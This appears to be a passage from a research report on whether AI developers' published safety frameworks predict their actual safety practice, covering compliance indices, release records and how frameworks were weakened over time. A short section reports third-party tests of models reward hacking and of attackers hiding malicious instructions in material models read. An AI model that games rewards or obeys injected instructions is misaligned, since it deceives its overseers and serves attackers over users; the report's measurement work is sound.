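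The effect of a close rival also depends on whether that rival tests its models. Aster's competitor clause releases it from its testing promise if a rival with an equally good model skips the tests, but gives it no reason to test less if that rival keeps the same promise, however close the race. A study that counts close rivals should therefore count those that test separately from those that don't.

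### Where the accounts make the same prediction

The table shows what each account predicts about safety practice. Accounts with the same letter in a column predict the same pattern, so a study that measures only that pattern cannot distinguish between them.

| Account | Link between promises and practice across developers | After adopting a promise | After weakening it | When pressure rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
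| Selection | Positive (A) | No change (A) | No change (A) | Declines as it would without the promise (A) |
| Binding | Positive (A) | Improves (B) | Declines (B) | Holds, then drops (B) |
| Decoupling | Little or none (B) | No change (A) | No change (A) | Declines as it would without the promise (A) |
| Pre-emption | Little or none (B) | Improves (B) | Declines (B) | Holds, then drops (B) |
| Conditional promises | Positive (A) | Improves if rivals adopt too (B) | Declines (B) | Holds until a rival stops complying (C) |

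Selection and decoupling make different predictions only in the first column, the comparison across developers. The same is true of binding and pre-emption. Developer fixed effects remove differences across developers, so a panel study that reports only changes within developers cannot distinguish between the theories in either pair, however much data it has. Such a study should also report the comparison across developers.

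If safety practice follows the progress of bills through a legislature more closely than it follows the dates of promises, pre-emption is a more likely explanation than binding. Changes in practice before a promise are also evidence, because under selection a developer that has become less careful may cut its testing first and then revise its framework to match.

Selection can also make a promise look binding. The developers that sign may be those whose founders are least willing to cut testing for commercial reasons, in which case they would cut testing less than other developers when competition intensifies, even if the promise had no effect. An analyst can check for this by comparing how the same developer responded to pressure before and after it made the promise.

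One developer may fit several rows. Its promise to publish test results could be binding, because customers notice whether the results appear, while its pledge to pause could be decoupled from what its managers would do.

### When reaching a threshold is expensive

An if-then commitment may cost a developer little until a model reaches the danger threshold and the developer has to pay for the promised response. If the developer also runs the tests and interprets the results, it has a motive to find that the model is still below the threshold.

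Let *K* be the cost of the promised response and *p* the probability, given the test results, that the model has really reached the threshold. If the developer wrongly reports that it has not, outsiders discover the error with probability *d*, and the developer then loses *L*. The expected cost of reporting "not reached" is *pdL*. A developer that considers only its own costs will acknowledge that the model has reached the threshold only if

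*p* > *K*/(*dL*).

Suppose that the response costs $100 million, that outsiders have a 20 percent chance of discovering an error, and that discovery would cost the developer $1 billion. The developer will acknowledge the threshold only if the probability that the model has reached it is above 50 percent. If competition raises the cost of the response to $180 million, the probability must be above 90 percent. At $200 million or more, no test result would lead the developer to acknowledge the threshold. If outside testers raise the chance of discovery to 60 percent, the required probability for a $180 million response falls from 90 to 30 percent.

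Competitive pressure can weaken safety practice without any developer visibly breaking a promise. If a promise requires an expensive response once tests show that a threshold has been reached, a developer can avoid the response by interpreting the tests favourably and reporting "not reached". The promises that require the most expensive responses may therefore have the fewest visible breaches. A larger penalty for openly breaking a promise would not help, because a developer that reports "not reached" never openly breaks it. The penalty might even make matters worse, because a favourable interpretation of the tests would become the only way to avoid both the penalty and the expensive response.

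Safety tests can be biased without anyone lying. Someone has to decide how many attempts a model gets at a task, which tools it may use and how much margin to allow for error. People who know that a delay would hurt the company may settle doubtful points in whichever way avoids one. They may also leave out a test, much as hospitals, according to Meyer and Rowan, try to ignore information on cure rates. The bias can also run the other way, with a developer announcing early that its model has reached a threshold for dangerous abilities. This may happen when the required response is easy to carry out, since those abilities are also impressive.

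Researchers should therefore record how thorough the tests were, who interpreted them and how close the results came to the threshold. They can then check whether developers classify borderline results as "not reached" more often when rivals are close.

### When a promise cannot be broken

Seeing a developer keep a promise is informative only if a careless developer might have broken it. Suppose careful developers keep a promise to give outside testers four weeks with a new model 90 percent of the time, and careless ones keep it 30 percent of the time. An observer who initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless should raise the probability that it is careful to 75 percent after seeing it keep this promise. If the promise was only to "consider appropriate safeguards", both kinds of developer would keep it every time, so the observer should stay at 50 percent.

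Vague wording can be part of decoupling. Meyer and Rowan write that decoupled organizations make their goals "ambiguous or vacuous". But a developer may also be vague because it does not yet know which tests will work.

A precise promise can also be uninformative if it requires nothing new. Downs and colleagues suggest measuring how far an agreement requires its signatories to depart from what they would have done without it. The baseline can be either their conduct when they signed or the earlier trend. Suppose a developer gave outside testers two weeks with its last model and now promises four. The promise adds two weeks compared with the last model, but only one compared with the trend if the developer had already been adding a week with each model.

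A developer may break a safety commitment without intending to. Some treaty scholars, whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, attribute most treaty violations to unclear wording, limited capacity or events outside a government's control. Similarly, a developer that does less testing than it promised may have chosen speed over safety, or it may have lost half of its testing team.

Vague promises also inflate compliance rates, because a promise too vague to break always counts as kept. A developer that keeps three of its six precise promises has a compliance rate of 50 percent. If it adds six vague promises, the rate rises to 75 percent with no change in its conduct.

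## Measuring what developers do

A study of whether promises predict conduct needs a measure of conduct that would stay the same if only the promises changed. Compliance rates would change, and so, to varying degrees, would the best-known scores for AI developers. Researchers base these scores on checklists of what companies disclose or on grades from expert panels, and companies supply much of the evidence for both. Records of particular releases and outside tests of finished models depend less on promises but can mislead in other ways.

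### Checklists of what companies disclose

To check compliance with the eight White House commitments of 2023, Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 indicators, each a phrase from the text. One is "external red-teaming", which means having outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses. For each of the 16 signatories, they searched the company's own publications up to 31 December 2024 and marked each indicator yes or no. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses.

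Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6 percent). The whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average company had about seven disputed indicators out of thirty. Companies earned about half of the available points, so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The scores are therefore much better than guesswork, but a difference of one or two indicators between companies means little.

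The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent, and Apple the lowest, at 13 percent.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Non-members | 10 | 40.7% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |

The early signatories are the six Forum members plus Inflection, which scored 37 percent, so comparing companies by early signing adds little separate evidence to comparing them by Forum membership. Forum membership also earned points directly, because Wang and colleagues largely relied on it to decide whether a company belonged to a body that shares information about risks. That indicator accounts for about 3 points of the 34-point gap between members and non-members.

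Every company in the data had signed much the same commitments, so signing cannot explain why one scored 83 percent and another 13 percent. Measuring the effect of signing would require applying the same 30 indicators to companies that had not signed, such as xAI and Mistral, and to the signatories' conduct before July 2023.

A "no" means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven without disclosing it and score badly. This is a particular problem for the protection of model weights, since a company may have good reason not to describe its defences. Wang and colleagues report two averages for that commitment, 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in their results. Palantir's score accounts for the whole difference. They list Palantir among eleven companies with no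 points for security, but their table gives it all three. Without those three points, the averages for non-members and for the September signatories would each be about one percentage point lower.

A "yes" can also be misleading. Watermarking, or marking audio and images as made by AI, had the highest average score of any commitment, at 92 percent, partly because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically. Such a company received four of its thirty points this way. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted those steps, which made the scoring more consistent but the scores less informative about overall conduct.

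The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses a similar checklist but doesn't tie it to a promise. It awards up to 100 points for disclosures about how a company builds its models, what they can do and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) contains the most recent scores. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. However, the 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators, so the fall may partly reflect a harder test. Comparing each company with that year's average roughly corrects for this. Meta was 2 points above the average in 2024 and 9 below it in 2025, so it fell 11 points relative to the average, compared with 29 points in its raw score. This correction assumes that the two editions covered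 a similar mix of companies and that the new indicators were equally hard for all of them.

Stanford HAI concludes from the pattern of scores that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, not on industry-wide incentives. If so, lasting differences between developers would be a better explanation than competitive pressure. But incentives can also differ between companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that companies selling to other businesses are considerably more transparent than the rest. The four companies that do so earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine for transparency about how they build their models. Business customers may demand more information.

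Transparency is also a poor measure of safety practice in studies of competition. A developer that stops describing its training data may be keeping a method from its rivals while testing its models as thoroughly as before. If a study used transparency as its outcome, competition would seem to weaken safety even if it had only made companies more secretive. The two checklists are not fully independent, because they share two authors and Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the first Transparency Index.

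### Grades from an expert panel

Expert panels can take account of evidence that a yes-or-no indicator misses. The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. The institute's staff collect company documents, benchmark results, news reports and companies' answers to the institute's survey. Independent experts then give each company a letter grade in each of six domains, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain and then averages the six domains, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0. It keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much the experts disagreed.

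The Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its AI Safety Index in late 2024, with seven experts grading six companies. In July 2025, six experts graded seven companies. Anthropic received a C+ and OpenAI a C, while Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failed, according to Bug's Croatian article *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*. For the December edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), eight reviewers graded eight companies using 35 indicators. The Summer 2026 edition has seven reviewers, nine companies and 37 indicators, and covers evidence up to 3 June 2026.

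| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – |

The gap between the top three and the rest is large and stable. Smaller movements are much harder to interpret, partly because companies can change their grades by disclosing more. Hardin (2025), in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, attributes OpenAI's rise to second place in July 2025 partly to greater transparency, including a published whistleblower policy and information it gave the institute for the Index. Between the last two editions, Meta, which had just begun answering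 the institute's survey, rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI, which had just stopped, fell from fourth to seventh. Their conduct may also have changed, but the grades don't distinguish that from a change in what the reviewers could see.

The grading also changed. Two reviewers left after the Winter edition and one joined. The institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use to the Current Harms domain, so a company's grade there could fall because of military contracts it already had. A study should therefore use these grades mainly to compare companies within an edition.

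Several companies and reviewers have a stake in how people read the scores. Mistral, which publishes models that users can download and modify, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Chinese companies publish fewer voluntary policies, partly because binding rules already cover some of the same topics, and the institute now gives its reviewers a guide to those rules. The institute also campaigns for AI regulation, and low grades help its case. A study that uses the grades should check whether its results hold without them, though none of this makes the grades wrong.

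The Summer 2026 edition reports that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, "making stated commitments an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice." This judgement about three companies is based on comparing what executives say with what their companies sell and lobby for, but a company could lobby against a safety law and still run every test in its safety framework. The reviewers did not count how often companies had kept specific promises or compare promises with competitive pressure as predictors.

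Cumming (2025) announced the Winter edition's results in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. The title suggests widespread broken promises, but the corresponding finding compares companies' practices with "emerging global standards" such as the EU's code of practice, and a company can fall short of that code while doing everything it promised.

Reviewers in 2026 also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning their pause pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode. The promises had begun to erode, but the evidence on practice is mixed. In Risk Assessment, the domain that covers testing, Anthropic and OpenAI each fell from B to C+, Google DeepMind stayed at C+ and Meta rose from D to D+.

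### When the outcome already contains the promise

An index that gives points for promises cannot fairly test whether promises predict practice. At least seven of the 37 indicators in the Summer 2026 edition give points for promises or endorsements. Four are based on the company's published safety framework. The others cover the Seoul pledge to publish such a framework, the EU's code of practice and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Four companies had no framework, but reviewers raised their grades in the Safety Frameworks domain because they had signed other commitments.

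Suppose Birch, one of the invented developers from earlier, hires a lawyer to write a much better framework but changes nothing about how it tests its models. Its Safety Frameworks grade rises from D to B, or from 1 point to 3. Since that domain is one of six, Birch's overall score rises by 2/6, or 0.33, which is more than the 0.22 Meta gained between the last two editions. An analyst who used overall scores to measure practice would wrongly conclude that Birch's practice improved right after it made stronger promises.

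Wang and colleagues' indicators cover only the promises in the White House text, so a company gets no credit for other safety work. One indicator also treats an agreement as conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government because they had signed memoranda allowing the US AI Safety Institute to test their models. That access would count as practice only if the institute had used it.

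An analyst can remedy this by excluding promises from the measure of practice. The Future of Life Institute instructs its reviewers to base the Risk Assessment domain on assessments that companies have carried out, not on stated commitments, and it describes Current Harms as a measure of demonstrated outcomes. Those two domains can represent practice, and the Safety Frameworks domain can represent promises.

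### A correlation of 0.93

The table converts the Summer 2026 letter grades into points, with a plus or minus worth about 0.3.

| Company | Safety Frameworks | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Mean of Risk Assessment and Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.50 |
| OpenAI | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.15 |
| Meta | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.00 |
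| Z.ai | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Mistral | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 to 1. The average company has 1.23 points for its framework and 1.13 for practice. To find the correlation, take each company's distance from both averages, multiply the two distances and add up the nine products, which gives 6.66. The squared distances add up to 7.76 for frameworks and 6.63 for practice. The correlation is

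6.66 / √(7.76 × 6.63) = 0.93.

This figure is weak evidence that better frameworks improve companies' practice, because the two sets of grades would probably move together even if frameworks had no influence. The same calculation for Winter 2025 gives 0.73, which is still high but has the same limitation. Neither result therefore does much to contradict the institute's warning about unreliable commitments.

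The same small panel grades both domains, though not every reviewer grades every domain. Reviewers know which company they are grading, and one who admires a company's framework may judge its testing more generously, which psychologists call a halo effect. The companies also control what the panel sees, so a company that publishes little will do badly in both domains, whatever it does in private. Four of the nine had no published framework, and all four received an F in Risk Assessment, where reviewers found little or nothing to assess.

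Other grades from the same edition suggest that safety frameworks have no special role. The grades for Governance and Accountability, which covers legal structure and whistleblower protection, have a correlation of 0.94 with the practice grades. For Information Sharing, which covers published instructions for chatbots, the correlation is 0.97. If these grades correlate with good practice at least as closely as the grades for safety frameworks do, all of them may simply reflect which companies are large, open and well regarded.

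Market position could also produce the pattern. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the best grades and are market leaders, with money for safety teams and, at times, a lead over most rivals. The race models in which a larger lead allows more caution would predict good practice from these companies even if they had promised nothing. Among the other six companies, the correlation is 0.73, but with so few companies, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in ten.

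Comparing each company's grades over time gives a different result from comparing companies with each other. For the eight companies in both recent editions, the correlation between the change in the framework grade and the change in the practice grades is about −0.1, so companies whose frameworks improved did not tend to improve their practice. This is weak evidence too, since the editions are only seven months apart and both the panel and the indicators changed. The framework grade is also an imperfect measure of how much a company promises. Anthropic's rose from C+ to B− in an edition where reviewers criticized the company for weakening its pause pledge but praised its detailed definitions and thresholds.

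### Records of particular releases

An index gives each developer one score per edition. Records of conduct can give one observation for every model a developer releases, so they are far better for studying how each developer changes over time. They also describe specific acts that a researcher can compare with the developer's earlier promises.

| Record | What it captures | Who controls the data | How it misleads |
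|---|---|---|---|
| Days of testing before release | Time the developer was willing to spend | Mostly the developer | Time is not effort, and a delay may have another cause |
| Delay of the safety report | Whether the public could see test results at launch | The developer chooses both dates, but anyone can record them | A prompt report may contain very little |
| Outside testers' access | Whether anyone independent could find a problem | The developer and the testers | Access may be brief, paid or limited to a weaker version |
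| Incidents | Harm that safety practice failed to prevent | Victims, courts, journalists and the developer | Popular products and good monitoring produce more reports |

The number of days spent on testing is the most direct measure of what a developer gives up under competitive pressure, but the amount of work done in a week can vary widely. A developer that switched from ten testers working for four weeks to forty testers working for one week would seem to have cut its testing by three quarters, even though the total labour was the same. Researchers should therefore record the dates of testing together with the number of testers and the computing power used, if the developer discloses this information.

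The date of release can be just as uncertain. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government asked for time to assess it. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July 2026. Counting the days until public release would credit OpenAI with caution that the government requested, while counting only until the limited release would leave out testing done before most people could use the model. A study should record both dates and note who asked for any delay.

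Companies may also use a model widely internally before they release it. In the 2026 Index, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and it indicated that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". An employee could misuse such a model or let it damage the company's systems long before release. The relevant measure for those risks is how much testing the company did before internal use began, but almost no company discloses when it began.

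Safety report delay is the number of days between a model's release and the publication of a document describing its safety tests. Outsiders can record it without the company's help, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the company. The main statistical problem is that some reports never appear. Suppose two developers, Aster and Birch, each release three models. Aster publishes its reports after 0, 10 and 20 days, while Birch publishes one report on the day of release and none for its other two models. If the analyst drops the missing reports, Aster's average delay is 10 days and Birch's is 0. Survival analysis avoids this error by treating each missing report as a delay of at least the time since the model's release.

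A company under pressure might publish a few vague pages on time, so researchers can't judge a report by its date alone. They can list beforehand what a report must contain, such as the tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons and their results, and measure the delay until all of it is public. If a law requires the report at launch, a delay of zero is weak evidence of what the developer would have chosen.

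With outside access, someone other than the developer knows what happened, so a researcher can ask testers how long they had, whether the developer had switched off the model's safeguards and whether they were free to publish. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their financial and other ties to outside evaluators. Its reviewers credited OpenAI with diverse external testing but noted that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind had paid testers, and they found almost no fully independent review in the industry. Payment gives testers a reason to keep the developer happy, though it doesn't make their tests worthless. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent testers from answering a researcher's questions.

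Counting incidents comes closest to measuring what safety practice is meant to prevent, but raw counts favour small companies with poor monitoring. Suppose Aster has 100 million users and 20 reported incidents, and Birch has 5 million users and 4 reported incidents. Aster has five times as many reports but a quarter as many per user. If Aster detects half of its incidents and Birch a tenth, each had 40, and Birch's rate per user is twenty times Aster's. Nobody outside the companies knows the detection rates, so incidents are more useful as individual cases to investigate than as a score. Incident counts are especially uninformative about catastrophes, which may not happen for years even if every developer is careless.

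### Tests of the finished model

Outside researchers can also test a model after its release, without relying on the developer's account. The Current Harms domain of the AI Safety Index draws partly on benchmarks of this kind. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another, which measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. The benchmark includes attempts to talk a model out of a refusal. Developers get no points for their safety frameworks.

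Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, covers a wider range of problems in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result when attackers hid malicious instructions in material the models had to read. Attackers succeeded against it within fifteen attempts 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 94.3 percent for an Nvidia model. Google's position depends on the hazard and the model, so researchers should choose both before they look at the results. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently, though it developed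 twelve new benchmarks with Nvidia, one of the companies it tests.

These tests measure the results of safety practice, but other factors also affect those results. Developers may train a model to pass a well-known benchmark without making it safer elsewhere. A refusal test also doesn't show whether anyone checked before release that the model could not help build a weapon. More capable models may resist tricks better because they understand them better, so a developer with a large capability lead would get better results without doing more safety work. Since a lead is also one measure of low competitive pressure, a study that used these tests would exaggerate how well pressure predicts practice, just as an index that rewards frameworks exaggerates how well commitments predict it.

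## Measuring what developers promise and when it changes

To test whether promises predict practice, researchers need to know how much each developer was promising on a given date. Safety frameworks are the main source, since they are public and usually carry a version number and a date. Developers revise them, sometimes by only a word or two, so researchers have to compare versions closely.

### Splitting a framework into commitments

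The most detailed procedure so far is the codebook, or set of coding rules, in Zhu's study. A coder lists every sentence in which the developer commits itself to a practice, however weakly, including both a promise that the company "will" test each model and a remark that it "may" consult outside experts. A present-tense statement that the company tests each model counts as a firm promise, because in a policy it describes a standing practice. The coder leaves out definitions, general remarks about risk and reports of past tests.

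The coder then finds each commitment's counterpart in the next version and compares the two on six points. A change on any of them counts as material. The table compares a clause from Meta's February 2025 framework in this way with its counterpart in the April 2026 replacement. The clause covers models that testing has found to pose a "high" risk of helping to cause a catastrophe.

| Point of comparison | February 2025 | April 2026 | Change |
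|---|---|---|---|
| Scope (what the promise covers) | External release | External deployment | None |
| Trigger (what activates it) | Evaluations indicate high risk | Tests before safeguards suggest high risk | Little |
| Actor (who must act) | Meta | Meta | None |
| Strength of obligation | "will not" | "will not" | None |
| Disclosure (what others will learn) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
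| Consequence (what follows) | No release; reduce the risk to moderate | No release unless strong evidence shows that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | Weaker |

In its list of changes, Meta describes this as a move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." Zhu coded the clause as weakened but flagged it as moving in both directions, probably because Meta now also requires evidence that the safeguards withstand attack. Zhu counts any mixed change as a weakening. The practical difference may be small, since the older clause also required Meta to reduce the risk to moderate and arguably allowed a release after that. A search for weaker verbs would have missed the change.

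The choice of verb matters in other clauses. Zhu ranks "must", "will" and plain statements of practice highest, followed by "aim" or "intend", then "may" or "consider", and finally recommendations. xAI's commitment to notify law enforcement dropped two steps on this scale in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues found that its February draft promised to do so immediately, while the August version said only that it "may" do so.

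Other cases are harder to code. Under Zhu's rules, a list that begins with "including" defines what a promise covers, so dropping an item is material, but a list that begins with "for example" only illustrates it. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to describe progress accelerating, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. In September 2025 the company changed the comparison to "historical rates". Zhu coded this as a weakening because the threshold had lost its numerical benchmark. A strict reader could treat "2x" as only an example, but would still have to decide whether removing the years matters. The new wording also covers only models that somebody has used to speed up research, whereas the old wording included models that could be used this way.

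### What Zhu found

Zhu collected 43 framework versions from the twelve developers that have published a framework. Nine are files that a developer replaced without changing the version label, and three are Korean-language versions of Naver's framework, which leaves 31 distinct versions. Zhu then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

Developers materially changed 306 existing commitments. In 230 cases, or 75 percent, they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That percentage excludes 173 commitments that developers added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, those 230 cases would make up 48 percent of all material changes.

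The table gives Zhu's counts for each revision. The last column is calculated from those counts. It is the number of commitments that became stronger minus the number that became weaker, divided by the number of commitments in the earlier version. For OpenAI, this is (2 − 30)/41, or −68 percent.

| Revision | Earlier commitments | Weaker, removed or moved | Stronger | Added | Net change to existing commitments |
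|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 | −51% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 | −75% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 | −68% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 | −30% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 | +10% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 | +4% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 | −13% |
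| Naver, July 2026 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 | −41% |
| xAI, February 2025 | 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2% |
| xAI, August 2025 | 42 | 17 | 10 | 7 | −17% |
| xAI, December 2025 | 43 | 1 | 3 | 5 | +5% |
| xAI, June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 10 | 10 | −29% |

These figures give every commitment equal weight. Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six counts as one weakening, the same as Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause training until its security was adequate. A study should therefore record the pause pledge as a separate variable and choose any other weights before looking at the data on practice.

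A count of changes can also differ from a reader's judgement of the whole document. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for reducing risk, although Zhu coded 30 of the 32 changes to existing commitments as weakenings. OpenAI has an interest in describing its framework favourably, but an independent review in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also called the new version "clearly better". The reviewer liked its structure and its new attention to misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend) when OpenAI uses models internally, but complained that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. A framework can become a better plan while binding the developer less, so a study of promises needs to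 measure what the developer is bound to do.

The main weakness of Zhu's data is that no human coded them independently. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, helped with the first round of coding and later repeated it three times, and two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty items. The models agreed closely on which changes were material and in which direction, but models from one company may make the same mistakes. Zhu also wrote the codebook and settled the disagreements. Anthropic's two revisions account for 103 of the 230 weakenings, so the models were often coding changes made by their own developer. Without Anthropic, the share of weakenings is 67 percent. Anyone who uses the data should have a sample recoded by people who have not seen Zhu's codes.

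### Changes that developers did not announce

Zhu also checked whether a reader would learn from the developer's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post, that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction. Developers published such an account for eight of the twelve revisions; the other four were xAI's. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, including additions, and developers did not fully announce 64 percent of them. In about half of these cases, they named the commitment or the group it belonged to. Zhu's lenient count of unannounced changes includes only those that went entirely unmentioned, which were 30 percent of the total.

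OpenAI promised in its December 2023 framework to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. The April 2025 version contains only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions the change. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, warned at the time that the changelog was incomplete.

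Developers fully announced 57 of the 187 weakenings in these revisions (30 percent) and 26 of the 54 strengthenings (48 percent). An analyst who relied on announcements would therefore conclude that weakenings made up 69 percent of the changes to existing commitments, when the true figure is 78 percent.

Decoupling would explain this gap, but the gap almost disappears on the lenient count, where developers left 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings entirely unmentioned. The evidence for decoupling therefore depends on the distinction between full and partial announcements, which the coders disagreed on most. The two models that coded the sample scored 0.59 and 0.60 for agreement with Zhu's codes for announcements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

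### Scoring a whole framework

Zhu measures changes but doesn't show how strong a framework was to begin with. Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, rated the frameworks of the same twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, with lower marks for phrases like "we may consider", and weighted four areas equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

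Anthropic scored 34 percent and OpenAI 33, followed by G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18, xAI and Nvidia 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The median was 18 percent. A developer that matched the highest-scoring developer on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

This method distinguishes between promises that a yes-or-no checklist would treat alike. Stelling and colleagues scored none of the halting conditions counted by METR above 50 percent. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each scored 50 percent, but xAI had written only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system.

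The scores measure what a framework contains, not whether the developer follows it or has set sensible danger thresholds. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Another possible explanation they give for good scores outside the leading companies is that developers with less capable models face less pressure to carry out their promises, so they can make ambitious ones more easily. If that is right, low competitive pressure could produce strong promises that have never been tested, and researchers should record how close each developer's models are to its own thresholds.

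The scores describe one moment, and Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, which it replaced in February 2026. To track promises over time, researchers would have to apply the same criteria to all 31 distinct versions, for a total of 2,015 scores. Stelling and colleagues rescored xAI and Google DeepMind, which revised their frameworks during the project, and several of the two developers' scores fell. Zhu also found that both revisions weakened more commitments than they strengthened. The two findings are only partly independent, because Zhu used some of the same clauses as examples when setting the coding rules.

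### Choices that affect the measure

The number of commitments in a framework and their strength should be separate variables, because a longer framework isn't necessarily a stronger one. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but with "weak teeth". Meta added 57 commitments to a framework that had contained 49, which would roughly double a simple count, but the net change to its existing commitments was only +4 percent.

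Competitor clauses also need their own variable, separate from other weakenings, because they tie a developer's promises to competition. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. Zhu treats such clauses as weakenings, as do Stelling and colleagues, because they add circumstances in which a developer may do less.

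Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version of its framework, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Zhu quotes a passage in which Anthropic promises to delay development as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If a rival catches up, the promise weakens without any change to the text. An analyst who subtracted a point for the clause in February 2026 and never updated the score would miss this, so the data should also show what triggers the clause and when that happened.

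Announcements can give the wrong date for a change, and some changes are not announced. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, but Zhu's September corpus contains no new version. Dating the change to August would record a revision before anyone could tell whether it made the promises stronger or weaker. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework without an announcement and kept the same version label, although the new file no longer covered models that merely matched the most advanced ones.

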